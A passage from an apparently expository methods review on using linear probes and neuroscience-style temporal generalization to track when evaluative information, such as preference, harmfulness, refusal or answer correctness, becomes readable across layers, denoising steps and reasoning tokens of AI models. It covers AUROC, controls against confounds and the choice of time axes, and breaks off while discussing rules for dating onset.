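# Tracking when value-relevant information appears during a model's computation

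## What is being tracked, and where the method comes from

Many AI models produce their output through a series of internal steps. At each step the model holds a long list of numbers, called its activations. Researchers can often use these numbers to predict a judgement of worth, such as whether people will like the picture the model is making, whether a request is harmful, or whether an answer will turn out right. Such information is evaluative, or value-relevant. Tracking it means finding the first step at which researchers can read it from the activations, then checking whether it keeps the same format to the end, fades, or changes format.

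Suppose an image generator turns random noise into a picture in fifty rounds, and a simple classifier fitted to the activations of the last round predicts well which pictures people will rate beautiful. That information may already be present at round ten, but in a different form that the classifier from round fifty can't read. Presence and form therefore need separate tests. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports direct evidence of presence, finding that activations a fifth of the way through generation are enough to rank starting noises by the quality of the images they lead to. But each checkpoint in that work had its own classifier, so the results don't show whether the form stayed the same. To test this, researchers can use temporal generalization, a technique from cognitive neuroscience in which they train a classifier at one moment and test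 it at every other.

### Layers, denoising steps and reasoning tokens

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. In each layer, an attention mechanism brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network then processes each vector on its own. Both add their results to the vector rather than replacing it. The vector therefore keeps the same number of entries throughout, so a researcher can apply a classifier fitted at layer 12 to vectors at layer 20, although it may not be accurate there. After the final layer, the model uses the last token's vector to compute probabilities for the next token.

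Diffusion models generate images, and increasingly video and text, by removing noise. Training gradually adds noise to real examples until each becomes a sample from a known distribution, usually a Gaussian (*On the Asymptotic Redundancy of Timestep Conditioning in Diffusion Models*, 2026). A network learns to estimate the noise at every stage. Generation starts from pure noise. At each denoising step, the network estimates the noise and a sampler removes part of it, so "early" steps are those with high noise. Most of these networks also receive the current timestep as an input.

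The denoising network is often a transformer, so every denoising step includes a full pass through the layers. A researcher can therefore track information across layers, across denoising steps, or across both. *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) tracks it across both and uses a separate classifier for every layer boundary and every noise level.

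Language models generate one token at a time, and each new token becomes input for the next, so token position is a further axis for tracking information. Reasoning models generate a long stretch of working before the answer, and position in that working can serve as the step. *Priors in Time* (2025) finds that a language model's activations at one token correlate with the preceding context, so these positions are far from independent.

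### Linear probes, held-out testing and AUROC

The simple classifier in the opening example is a linear probe. For an activation with numbers h₁ to h_d it computes

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

Fitting means choosing the weights w and the offset b so that the score is high for beautiful pictures and low for the rest. If the label is a rating rather than a yes-or-no category, the same formula works as a regression. Neuroscientists call this tool a decoder.

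The probe is kept simple because a more powerful one could detect information before the model has made it explicit. *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* (2026) writes an image's human-preference score, a separate model's estimate of how desirable people would find the image, as a function of the prompt and the starting noise. If the sampler adds no fresh randomness, those two inputs fix the score before the first denoising step. The information is therefore present from the start, but extracting it takes the whole remaining computation. A weighted sum can read it only after later steps have changed its form. King and Dehaene (2014), in *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations*, make a parallel point about vision. The first visual area of the cortex contains everything needed to identify a face, but in a tangled form. A sufficiently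 powerful nonlinear decoder could extract even abstract information from it, so such a decoder would reveal little about when the brain had made that information explicit.

A probe with thousands of weights can memorise a few hundred examples, so researchers test it on held-out examples that were not used to fit it. An image at step 10 is nearly the same at step 11, so a probe trained on it at one step and tested on it at the other may only recognise the individual image. King and Dehaene therefore require held-out examples for every combination of training and testing times.

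The usual score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or simply AUC). It equals the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, if three beautiful pictures get scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two plain ones get 0.6 and 0.2, there are six ways to pair a beautiful picture with a plain one. The beautiful picture scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means the probe ranks the cases backwards.

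King and Dehaene prefer AUROC to plain accuracy because applying a probe at another step can shift every score by the same amount. If the scores shift upwards, the probe may classify every picture as beautiful, and its accuracy then falls to the share of beautiful pictures in the test set. The AUROC stays the same because the ranking of the pictures doesn't change.

### Stable, transient or transformed

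An AUROC of 0.82 at step 50 does not show whether the information became readable at step 3 or step 49. Same-step decoding, which fits a new probe at every step and plots the scores, can show when the information became readable. It cannot show whether the information stayed in the same format, because each probe can learn different weights.

In *From Thought to Action*, Zhang, Lévy and colleagues (2025) could decode a typed letter from the brain activity of 35 skilled typists for about 1.1 seconds. A decoder trained at the moment of the keystroke worked for only 280 milliseconds of that time. Scores from decoders trained and tested at the same moment would, on their own, have suggested one long-lasting signal.

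Applying probes across steps separates the possibilities. The scores in this table are invented, for a label tested at steps 10 and 50.

| Verdict | Trained and tested at 10 | Trained and tested at 50 | Trained at 10, tested at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Transient | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Transformed | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.52 |

Information is stable when a probe trained at one step works at later steps about as well as probes trained there. It is transient when it is readable for a while and then even a freshly trained probe fails. It is transformed when each step's own probe works at that step but not at others. Freshly trained probes are needed to distinguish transient from transformed information, because the old probe fails in both cases.

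For the beautiful picture, the probe at step 50 works, so the information is not transient. It may be stable or transformed, or it may not yet be readable at step 10, in which case a probe trained at step 10 fails at step 10 too. Real results are less clear-cut than the table. *Stimulus Feature-Specific Information Flow Along the Columnar Cortical Microcircuit*, an analysis of spiking neurons, lists gradual decay and later recurrence among the possible outcomes.

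### From single neurons to whole-brain recordings

Cross-time decoding developed through work on recordings from monkeys. Meyers, Freedman and colleagues (2008), in *Dynamic Population Coding of Category Information in Inferior Temporal and Prefrontal Cortex*, analysed 443 neurons from the inferior temporal cortex, which handles object vision, and 525 from the prefrontal cortex. Two macaques saw a computer-made blend of cats and dogs for 600 milliseconds, waited a second, saw another blend, and had to judge whether both belonged to the same category, cat or dog.

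This experiment produced two of the three verdicts. A classifier trained on inferior temporal activity identified which of 42 pictures the monkey was viewing 17.5% of the time, against 2.4% by chance, but only while the picture was on the screen, so that information was transient. Category information lasted into the delay and decision periods, as the task required, but classifiers worked best at the time point they were trained on, and in the prefrontal cortex they hardly transferred from one period to another. Meyers and colleagues then removed the 64 neurons (of 256) that were most informative at a given moment. Decoding accuracy fell at that moment but was largely unchanged at others, so different neurons carried the category at different times. One limitation is that most of the neurons came from separate sessions, and the analysis treated them as if they had been recorded together.

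Stokes, Kusunoki and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic Coding for Cognitive Control in Prefrontal Cortex*, followed 627 prefrontal neurons after a cue told the monkey which picture to look for. A classifier trained 100 to 150 milliseconds after the cue was useless beyond about 200 milliseconds, although classifiers trained at those later times did well. The code had settled by 400 to 450 milliseconds, and a classifier trained in that window kept working into the delay. Because the same information can be transformed at first and stable later, a single label for a model's whole run can hide the change, and each label should apply to a particular stretch of steps.

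Early users had their own terms for the method. For example, *The neural decoding toolbox*, a software package for such analyses, plots a "temporal cross-training matrix". King and Dehaene gave the method its general form and argued for using it on human recordings. They train one classifier per time slice, test each at all times, and arrange the scores in a temporal generalization matrix. A sustained code fills a square in the matrix, while a chain of short-lived codes leaves only a diagonal band. In their simulations, testing classifiers only at the times they were trained on could not distinguish between a sustained code, a chain, and a code that switches off and later returns. In the published matrices they collected, the inferior temporal cortex produced a square in one task and a diagonal in another.

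### The experiment with unexpected sounds

*Two Distinct Dynamic Modes Subtend the Detection of Unexpected Sounds* (King, Gramfort and colleagues, 2014) provides the clearest early demonstration in humans. Nine volunteers listened to series of five sounds while 306 sensors around the head measured their brains' magnetic fields, a technique called magnetoencephalography (MEG). All five sounds were identical in some series, while in others the fifth differed, violating a local expectation built up within the series.

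The design also created surprise on a longer timescale. In half of the block types, 80% of the series consisted of five identical sounds. In the other half, 80% ended on the odd sound, so five identical sounds were rare and violated a global expectation about which series comes next. The researchers could therefore test the effects of local and global surprise separately in the same 780 trials. In theory, local surprise should produce an error signal that travels through a succession of brain areas, while global surprise should trigger an update of working memory that holds one pattern of activity in place.

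For each volunteer, they trained a linear classifier at every time sample and tested it at all the others. They kept training and test trials separate, even across time samples, because neighbouring samples share noise that a classifier could exploit.

Local surprise could be decoded for roughly 400 milliseconds, but each classifier worked for only about 100 of them. This produced a diagonal band, the mark of transformed information. A classifier trained at 114 milliseconds reached an AUROC of 0.71 at that time point but fell to 0.34, below chance, at 200 milliseconds. It was now tending to confuse expected sounds with unexpected ones, which showed that the pattern had partly reversed. If the pattern had only reversed, there would have been a moment when nothing could be decoded. But classifiers trained and tested at the same time point stayed above chance throughout, so a different pattern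 must also have appeared.

Global surprise gave a nearly square matrix from about 125 milliseconds to the end of the trial at 700. Most classifiers did about equally well throughout that window, though those trained before 350 milliseconds did slightly worse than classifiers trained at the time point being tested. This pattern is close to what a stable code would produce. The experiment had only nine participants, and the sensor recordings can't show what caused the flip. King and colleagues note that it could come from a brain area being activated and then inhibited, or from currents reversing direction as signals return from higher areas. The experiment does show that two kinds of surprise, both decodable for hundreds of milliseconds, can have quite different dynamics.

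### What carries over to AI models

The procedure can be used on artificial networks as well as brains. *Evidence for a deep, distributed and dynamic code for animacy* reports a test on a deep network that computes in ticks of simulated time. Classifiers trained on early ticks worked only on immediately neighbouring ticks, while those trained on later ticks worked across a wider window but failed on early ones.

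In language models, some information keeps a stable format across layers, while other information changes format. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) tested number probes from each layer on all other layers and found a consistent format with only minor shifts. In *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (2026), Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues took the method directly from King and Dehaene and applied it to word order in Greek sentences. Probes transferred broadly among layers 5 to 19 of their main model. A probe trained on layers 20 to 31 scored below chance on early layers, which suggests that the format had changed and not merely weakened. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) studied preferences, which are evaluative in the full sense, and also found that early-layer probes transfer poorly to late layers.

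Models have a large advantage over brains in this kind of study because a researcher can copy every activation exactly, at every step, and repeat the run. Brain recordings are far less complete and exact. *The Human Brain Encodes a Chronicle of Visual Events at Each Instant* (King and Wyart, 2021), for example, used 32 scalp electrodes, each of which picks up a noisy mixture of activity from many neurons. In a model, sensor noise can't affect how well a probe transfers, and researchers don't need to combine data from separate sessions. Chance still affects the results through the choice of prompts, the random starting noise and the number of examples.

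The analogy with neuroscience is weaker when comparing layers. A brain's wiring hardly changes within a second, and the sensors stay over the same tissue. Two transformer layers have different weights and carry out different computations, so a later layer may well rewrite what an earlier one produced. However, each layer adds its contribution to the vector, where it remains unless something later cancels it. An earlier layer's output could therefore plausibly persist or be rewritten, and only testing can show which. Denoising steps and token positions are closer to the neuroscience case, because the same weights run each time on a changed input.

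Unlike clock time, layer and step numbers mark different points in different models and runs. In the brain, 120 milliseconds after a sound is the same interval in every laboratory. But layer 20 is near the top of one model and in the lower third of another, and step 10 is the end of a ten-step image run but only a fifth of the way through a fifty-step one. *Diffusion Probe* (2026) shows that noise level can be a better measure of progress through an image run. Its predictor of final image quality performed about equally well in runs of 10, 25 and 50 steps when compared at equal noise levels.

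## Choosing the evaluative label and the time axis

Before fitting a probe, researchers choose the label it will predict and the series of steps along which they will look for the onset. A poor choice can determine the result. For example, one team might label requests as harmful or harmless and follow them through the model's layers, while another labels answers as right or wrong and follows them through the model's reasoning. Both could report that "value" appears early and mean quite different things.

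### Five targets that share a name

Studies of value in AI models have used at least five kinds of label. Human ratings record how much people like an output, such as a generated image. A model's choices record which of two options it takes. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, two models repeatedly chose which of two tasks to carry out, and the researchers converted the choices into one score per task. Pleasantness, which psychologists call valence, is a property of the content. For example, a story about a wedding is more pleasant than one about a funeral. Moral or harm status is whether an action is wrong or a request is dangerous. Expected success is the chance that the model's answer will be right.

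These labels often agree, which makes them easy to confuse. An ordinary assistant model avoids harmful tasks, so harm status and choice give nearly the same labels. The persona study separated them by changing the character the model plays. The researchers paired 500 harmful tasks with harmless rewrites on the same topics and inserted a reply that carried out each task. Under the default assistant, a probe trained on Gemma-3-27B's choices scored the harmful tasks 4.52 points below the harmless ones. When a prompt told the model to play an evil character, the same probe scored them 1.15 points above. The model's preferences had changed, but correct harm labels would not have, because the tasks were the same.

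The probe might only have picked up the wording of the evil prompt. To check, the researchers trained a second probe on a text encoder, a separate model that turns text into vectors, and applied it to the same conversations. The second probe's gap between harmless and harmful tasks shrank from 3.23 points to 1.01, but harmful tasks still scored lower. The encoder was a fair comparison, since its scores did reverse under a different prompt that told the model to lie.

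Information about whether a request is harmful and whether the model will refuse it can appear at different positions in the same prompt. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, a few formatting tokens later. The requests included harmless ones that the model wrongly refused and harmful ones that it wrongly accepted. Activations grouped mostly by harmfulness at the end of the instruction, and by whether the model was going to refuse at the end of the prompt. Using refusal as a stand-in for harm would therefore have pointed to the wrong token position.

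A model's reports about its feelings are also a poor substitute for its choices. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), ten models rated how monetary gains and losses would feel and made decisions about money. Their ratings showed an asymmetry between gains and losses when they judged outcomes one at a time, but this asymmetry was largely absent from their choices. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) similarly separates the expression of valence in language from its relationship with preferences and its role in goal-directed action. A probe trained on emotional stories gives the most direct evidence about expression.

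Even labels that vary independently in the data can overlap inside the model. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested moral, grammatical and economic value. They took 17 sentences ranging from very immoral to very moral and wrote four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors, so that morality and grammaticality varied independently. Human ratings of the two correlated at only 0.05. But when the researchers measured each sentence along a moral and a grammatical direction in the activations of Qwen2.5 7B, the two sets of scores correlated at up to 0.75. The model's written ratings showed the same overlap. On a scale from −10 to 10, it rated the grammar of an error-free sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop at −3.77.

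This matters for timing because the overlap changed from layer to layer. In a companion set of sentences that varied morality and the price of a background object, the same model's moral and economic scores had a correlation of 0.37 at an early layer and −0.80 at layer 17. If expensive objects had appeared mostly in the moral sentences, a price probe could have detected morality, and a researcher would have mistaken the changing overlap for a change in how the model represents price.

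### Input labels and outcome labels

The input fixes some labels before the model starts, such as whether a request is harmful or a story is sad. Outcome labels, such as the rating of the finished image or the correctness of the answer, are known only when the computation ends. A model's choice between two tasks is also an outcome, although the prompt may largely determine it.

When a linear probe decodes an input label early, it shows that the model has put information from the prompt into a linearly readable form. This can happen very early, since pleasure and pain can be decoded from a language model's first layers, and image attributes from the text encoder before denoising begins. When a probe predicts an outcome label early, the prediction shows how the run is going only if it is more accurate than one made from the prompt alone.

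The type of outcome also affects whether a researcher should expect to find it in the activations. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that refusing is a decision the model makes, so its activations must encode that decision by the time it acts. Correctness depends on whether the answer matches the world, which the model need not represent.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, could predict a model's success before it generated any tokens. They labelled competition mathematics problems by how hard students found them and by how often the model solved them over repeated attempts. Linear probes on the prompt's activations ranked problems by student difficulty with a correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, and by the model's own success rate with a correlation of 0.40 to 0.64. As GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer, the correlation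 for its own success fell from 0.58 to 0.40, while the correlation for student difficulty barely changed. A study that uses "expected success" as its label therefore needs to specify whether it means the students' success or the model's, because a problem can be hard for students and easy for the model.

If success is partly readable before the first token, a probe that reaches a high AUROC at token 50 may be reading nothing new. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, derives exactly how this inflates scores. AUROC compares right attempts with wrong ones, and each pair comes either from the same question or from two different questions. So

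pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within questions + (1 − λ) × AUROC between questions

where λ is the share of right–wrong pairs that come from the same question. Take an invented case with an easy question, which the model gets right in nine attempts of ten, and a hard one, which it gets right once in ten. A score that depends only on the question, high for the easy one and low for the hard one, contains no information about any particular attempt. There are ten right and ten wrong attempts, hence 100 pairs. Eighteen come from the same question and count as ties, worth half a point each. In 81 of the other 82, the right attempt is on the easy question and wins. The pooled AUROC is (9 + 81)/100 = 0.90, although the AUROC within questions is exactly 0.5.

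Bulut found the same pattern in real data, using 128 mathematics problems with 256 attempts each. A probe on the activations four tokens into the reasoning had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to the best published result of this kind. On the 22 problems with enough right and wrong attempts to compare, its AUROC within problems was 0.496, and it stayed at chance at all ten positions tested up to token 512. In a larger collection of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 answers, the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.873, without using the reasoning.

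The activations did contain some information about the individual attempt. When Bulut subtracted each problem's average activation and trained a new probe, it reached a within-problem AUROC of 0.556 at token 32, mostly because of three problems that the model rarely failed. The evidence comes from mathematics and one small model run at reduced numerical precision, so it doesn't rule out stronger forecasts elsewhere. But it does mean that a pooled AUROC from one attempt per question, where λ is zero, can't distinguish a forecast of the attempt's outcome from a measure of the question's difficulty.

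### Controls for a label

Four controls deal with most of these problems.

Matched pairs are meant to hold everything constant except the label. *Decoding Probing* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used sentence pairs that differ by a word or so, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim", and trained probes for grammaticality at every layer of GPT-2 XL. Word choice alone still predicted the label in some tasks. A classifier that averaged fixed word vectors and ignored word order scored above 0.9 on 26 of the 67 tasks (on F1, a measure that balances misses against false alarms), and the researchers dropped those tasks from the layer analysis.

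Testing a probe on topics left out of its training shows whether it has learned the label or the subjects that go with it. If most harmful examples concern weapons, a probe that detects weapons will appear to detect harm. In the persona study, when the researchers left out one topic at a time, the correlation between predicted and actual preference scores fell from 0.867 to 0.834 on Gemma and from 0.943 to 0.872 on the other model, so topic explained little of the result. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) did the same with moral scenarios, training on seven types of story and testing on the eighth.

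Training probes on shuffled labels shows what score the whole procedure gives when there is nothing to learn, which is not always the chance level. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) trained probes to pick the best of several finished answers, a task on which guessing succeeds 28% of the time. Probes trained on shuffled labels succeeded 33 to 42% of the time, and Kirin could not find out why. At an early layer, the real probe reached 40%, which is 12 points above chance but only six points above its own shuffled control. The comparison with the control is rough because each probe had only one shuffle.

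A text-only baseline predicts the label from the prompt or the visible output, without access to the activations. The simplest uses word counts, and the usual version, TF-IDF, gives more weight to words that are rare across the collection. A probe's high score can be less informative if such a baseline scores nearly as well. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal* reports a probe that recognised questions about events after the model's training cutoff with 98.2% accuracy, but text features alone reached 94 to 95% because the year in the question indicated the label. For correctness, the activations added about three percentage points or less.

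The strength of the baseline matters as much as its presence. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) describes a probe that predicts which families of physics problems will expose a model's reliance on shortcuts. The probe beat a TF-IDF classifier by 0.11 in AUROC, but its lead over a simple measure of the model's output uncertainty was only 0.033, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141.

### A correctness forecast and its text readers

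Kirin's main experiment shows how these controls work together. It used Ouro-RLTT, a looped language model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs the same stack of 48 layers four times on each token. The model answered 599 synthetic logic puzzles four times each, using a list of facts and rules to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown. Kirin tested whether the model's activations early in its reasoning could predict whether its final answer would be right.

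The forecast had to come before the stated conclusion, so Kirin wrote a detector for stated conclusions. Without looking at which answers were correct, Kirin chose the longest opening stretch that contained no stated conclusion in at least 75% of the training answers, which was 48 tokens. The test covered 412 held-out answers with no stated conclusion in their first 48 tokens. Of these answers, 45 turned out to be wrong.

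| Predictor, first 48 tokens | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Surface features: the model's confidence in the tokens it wrote | 0.515 |
| TF-IDF classifier on the prompt and those tokens | 0.641 |
| Linear probe on the activations | 0.758 |

The probe beat the word-count classifier by 0.118, with an interval from 0.032 to 0.206. This gap could mean that the activations contain something about the outcome that the text does not, or only that a word-count classifier misses information in the text. To check, Kirin also fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model well suited to classification, on the same prompts and tokens. It reached 0.770, level with the probe. Across questions, the experiment therefore gives no good reason to think that the activations contain more information about the outcome than the text does.

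The comparison was fragile. The original label used the model's last answer, and the model sometimes kept writing after it had answered. When Kirin relabelled each case by its first answer, DeBERTa fell to 0.523 while the probe rose to 0.777. Another fine-tuned reader, based on Qwen2.5-1.5B, had reached only 0.552 even under the original labels. The test set had few wrong answers, just 29 after relabelling, so a single reader's success or failure is weak evidence.

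Accounting for difficulty weakened the result further. The number of proof steps and the prompt length alone predicted correctness with a score of 0.686. Kirin therefore collected 1,164 new puzzles and gave the baseline six facts about each one. On these puzzles, the baseline scored 0.681, the probe 0.683, and DeBERTa 0.701. Adding the activations to the baseline raised its score by 0.053, with an interval that just included zero.

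Comparing two answers to the same puzzle controls for difficulty. The probe ranked the right answer above the wrong one in 74% of 73 held-out pairs, so it was detecting something about the attempt, probably how soon it would reach an answer. Later checks showed that the wrong answer came sooner in most pairs, and that the probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, against 52% of the rest. The TF-IDF classifier did just as well, at 75%. The most plausible explanation is that the model's opening words already differ when it is about to answer hastily, and that both the probe and the text readers detect this. The probe does predict correctness on this task, but someone reading the transcript could get most of the same information.

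### What stays fixed from one step to the next

Once the label is settled, the time axis determines what a comparison between two steps means. The steps may differ in the weights that process the activation, the coordinate system that gives its numbers meaning, or the input.

Across layers, the input stays the same while the weights change, and the meaning of the vector's entries may change with them. Layers are easy to align within one model because every example passes through all of them, and a single pass yields all the activations. The researcher still has to choose which token to read, and the harm and refusal results show how much can depend on that choice. Between models, the usual rule is to match layers by fractional depth, so that layer 12 of 24 corresponds to layer 24 of 48. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) used this rule to follow pleasantness through two models. The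 information reached similar peak strengths in both, but the two depth profiles ran in opposite directions. Equal fractional depth is convenient for plotting, but it does not show that two models have reached the same stage of processing.

Looped models, which are rare, allow a stricter comparison. A researcher can read layer 8 on the first loop and again on the fourth. The weights and the token are the same both times, so only the incoming activation differs.

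Token positions at a single layer also keep the weights fixed, but the input grows with every token, so any change may reflect the new word as much as the model's progress. Some models reason in continuous thoughts, which are activation vectors they feed back to themselves in place of words. For these models, the text-only baseline can use only the prompt. Conversation turns are a coarser version of the token axis, usually with one recording at the end of each turn. Much of the new input comes from someone else, so if a user complains in turn three, a probe at turn four can detect the complaint.

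Recording every layer at every token of a long run takes a lot of storage, so researchers keep selected positions or averages. Kirin's probe used an average over the prompt and the first 48 tokens, which can't show where in that stretch the information appeared. Companies that offer models only through an interface don't give access to the activations, so Cho and colleagues could test those models only through their answers and through related embedding models.

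### Lining up runs of different length

One reasoning run may take 300 tokens and another 9,000. Counting tokens from the start is the simplest rule, and it suits forecasts because it doesn't require knowing when the run will end. But short runs drop out as the count rises, so if wrong answers tend to be short, later positions contain a smaller share of them. In two of Bulut's problems, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones. For this reason, Bulut kept the same set of attempts up to token 128.

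Another rule measures position as the fraction of the run completed. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) divides reasoning into fifths and reports how well probes identify the kind of reasoning step in each, with AUROCs between 0.916 and 0.973. The first fifth has the highest score, but it covers seven kinds of step while the others cover five, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Fractions cause a worse problem for outcome labels, because nobody knows at token 500 whether the run is half finished, so a probe "at 50%" relies on information from the future. If run length predicts success, the position leaks information about the outcome. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) reports that accounting for length changes the interpretation of how activations move during reasoning.

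The third option is to align every run to the same event. Yu, Kong and colleagues read the activation from which the model produces the word that states its moral judgement, so in every example the model is about to state its judgement. The event must not depend on the label, and it must come before the answer if the aim is a forecast. Kirin's earlier experiments broke both conditions. One stopped reading at the line headed "final answer", but 56% of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion by then. Another, on school mathematics, stopped at the first appearance of the correct number, so where the text ended depended on whether the model had found that number.

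### Noised images and real generation runs

The weights and the shape of the image stay the same across denoising steps, while the noise level and the timestep signal change. Steps can be aligned by noise level. The difficulty is choosing how to obtain the activations, because there are two ways to produce an image at a given noise level.

The cheap way starts from a finished image x₀ and mixes in random noise ε:

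x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 at the last, cleanest step to nearly 0 at the start of generation. The signal-to-noise ratio is ᾱ_t/(1 − ᾱ_t), which is 9 when ᾱ_t = 0.9 and about 0.11 when ᾱ_t = 0.1. A researcher can take images that people have already rated, noise them to any level, and run the network once on each. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) does this with pairs of images, training a model to predict at every noise level which one people preferred. Starting from existing images is practical because most models that score images need a clean one, and *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that predicting the clean image from a noisy state in a single step is often inaccurate early in generation. Its method therefore begins with a clean image and a known sample of noise.

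The other way is to record a real run from pure noise to picture, save the activations at each step, and collect the rating afterwards. This is slower, but it gives the only direct evidence about when a forecast becomes possible, because the probe has to predict the rating of a picture that doesn't exist yet. With a noised image, the picture already exists under the noise, so a successful probe shows that information about quality survives that much noise.

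Noised images differ most from real runs at the start. At the highest noise level, a noised image retains almost nothing of the original, so no probe can do better than the prompt allows. In a real run that adds no randomness after the start, the initial noise and the prompt together determine the final image. An onset measured on noised images could therefore be much later than the true one.

Images in real runs also drift from the noised images the network trained on. In *Elucidating the SNR-t Bias of Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) noised 2,000 small photographs to every timestep and compared them with 2,000 real runs of the same network. The network's noise estimates were larger in the real runs at every timestep. They had also found that noisier inputs make the estimates larger, so they concluded that images in real runs are noisier than their timesteps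 indicate. *SOAR* (2026) explains that this kind of gap grows with the number of steps because each step starts from the result of the previous prediction, so early errors shift everything that follows. A probe trained on noised images may therefore fail on real runs only because the activations have shifted. Researchers who train a probe on one kind of image should test it on the other before they interpret its timing.

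| Time axis | Alignment rule | Usual mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | Layer number within a model, fraction of depth between models | Treating equal depth as equal progress |
| Loops | Same layer, successive loops | Changing layer and loop together, so that the weights change too |
| Denoising steps | Equal noise level, recorded in real runs | Dating a forecast from noised copies of finished images |
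| Reasoning tokens | Fixed count from the start, or an event chosen without the label | Using the final length, or a cut that depends on the right answer |
| Conversation turns | End of each turn, counted from the start or from a chosen event | Crediting the model with information that the user has just supplied |

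## Measuring when the information becomes readable

Once researchers have chosen a label and a time axis, they can read the onset from the curve of same-step scores. Where the onset falls depends on the information in the activations, but also on how the researchers split the examples, how many examples they have, which statistical rule they apply and how powerful the probe is.

### One probe per step

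Suppose a researcher has 1,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and a model with 50 layers. The researcher saves each prompt's activation at every layer and divides the prompts into five groups, or folds. At each layer, the researcher trains a probe on four folds and tests it on the fifth, repeating this until each fold has been the test fold once. The average AUROC over the five folds is that layer's point on the curve. Every layer uses the same prompts and folds, because otherwise a bump in the curve might only reflect an easier split.

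Related examples belong in the same fold. *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (2016) shows why, using MEG recordings of people who saw 24 animate and 24 inanimate objects, 32 times each. Holding out all trials of a picture together prevents a classifier from scoring well by recognising the picture instead of its category. This changed the scores mainly in the early part of the response, which determines the onset. In a language model, the equivalent precaution is to keep paraphrases of a prompt, or repeated runs from it, in one fold.

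Probes with thousands of weights usually need regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Researchers must choose the penalty's strength without using the test fold, so they split the training folds again, try several strengths there and keep the best. *Where meaning lives* (2026) used this nested procedure to predict human ratings of 4,000 words, with a separate regression for each layer. Researchers must also compute any rescaling of the activations from the training folds alone. Fixing the penalty in advance also keeps the test data from influencing it, but a strength that suits one layer may be wrong for another, because activations can be much larger in late layers.

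The researcher can add error bars to the curve with a bootstrap, drawing 1,000 prompts at random with replacement, recomputing the curve, and repeating this many times. The error bar at each step spans the middle 95% of the results. Copies of the same prompt must stay in one fold. If each prompt has several runs, the researcher draws prompts first and then runs within them.

Brain recordings allow a check for leaks, because nothing about a stimulus should be decodable before it appears. In the MEG tutorial's analysis, classifiers tested on their own training data "decoded" the category of pictures that people had not yet seen. Language models that process text from left to right allow a similar check. Two matched prompts that open with the same words have identical activations until the wording differs, so a probe that separates them earlier must be relying on a leak.

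### Onset, peak and offset

The onset is the first step from which the score is reliably above its baseline. The peak is the step with the highest score, and the offset is the last step before the score returns to baseline for good. Information that stays readable to the end has no offset, even if it weakens. For example, *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) reports that probes for voice pitch explained 46% of the variation at layer 24 and still 24% at layer 48.

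Peaks are easy to find but often unstable. If a curve has a long plateau, chance determines which step scores highest. The peak score is also inflated when researchers choose the peak and report its score on the same test data. With 100 test cases and 50 independent probes whose true accuracy is 50%, the best probe will score about 61% on average. Researchers should therefore choose the peak on one set of examples and report its score on another.

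Some curves start above baseline. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the identity of a word is easiest to read in the earliest layers and hardest around the middle. The onset is then the first layer, which only confirms that the input contained the information. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) instead measures scores relative to layer 0, which shows what the later layers add. In Gemma-2-2B, toxicity and sentiment became clearest in late layers and truthfulness in the middle. The scores for reasoning fell below their starting level between layers 6 and 14 and recovered at layer 15. For such a curve, researchers have to specify whether the onset is the first rise or the lasting one.

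### Rules for choosing the onset

Different rules can give different onsets for the same curve. These invented scores are an example, assuming that an AUROC above 0.55 is significant at the 5% level when tested on its own.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

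The simplest rule is to take the first significant step, which here is step 2. *Emerging Object Representations in the Visual System Predict Reaction Times for Categorization* dated the difference between animate and inanimate objects to 60 milliseconds, the first time point above chance.

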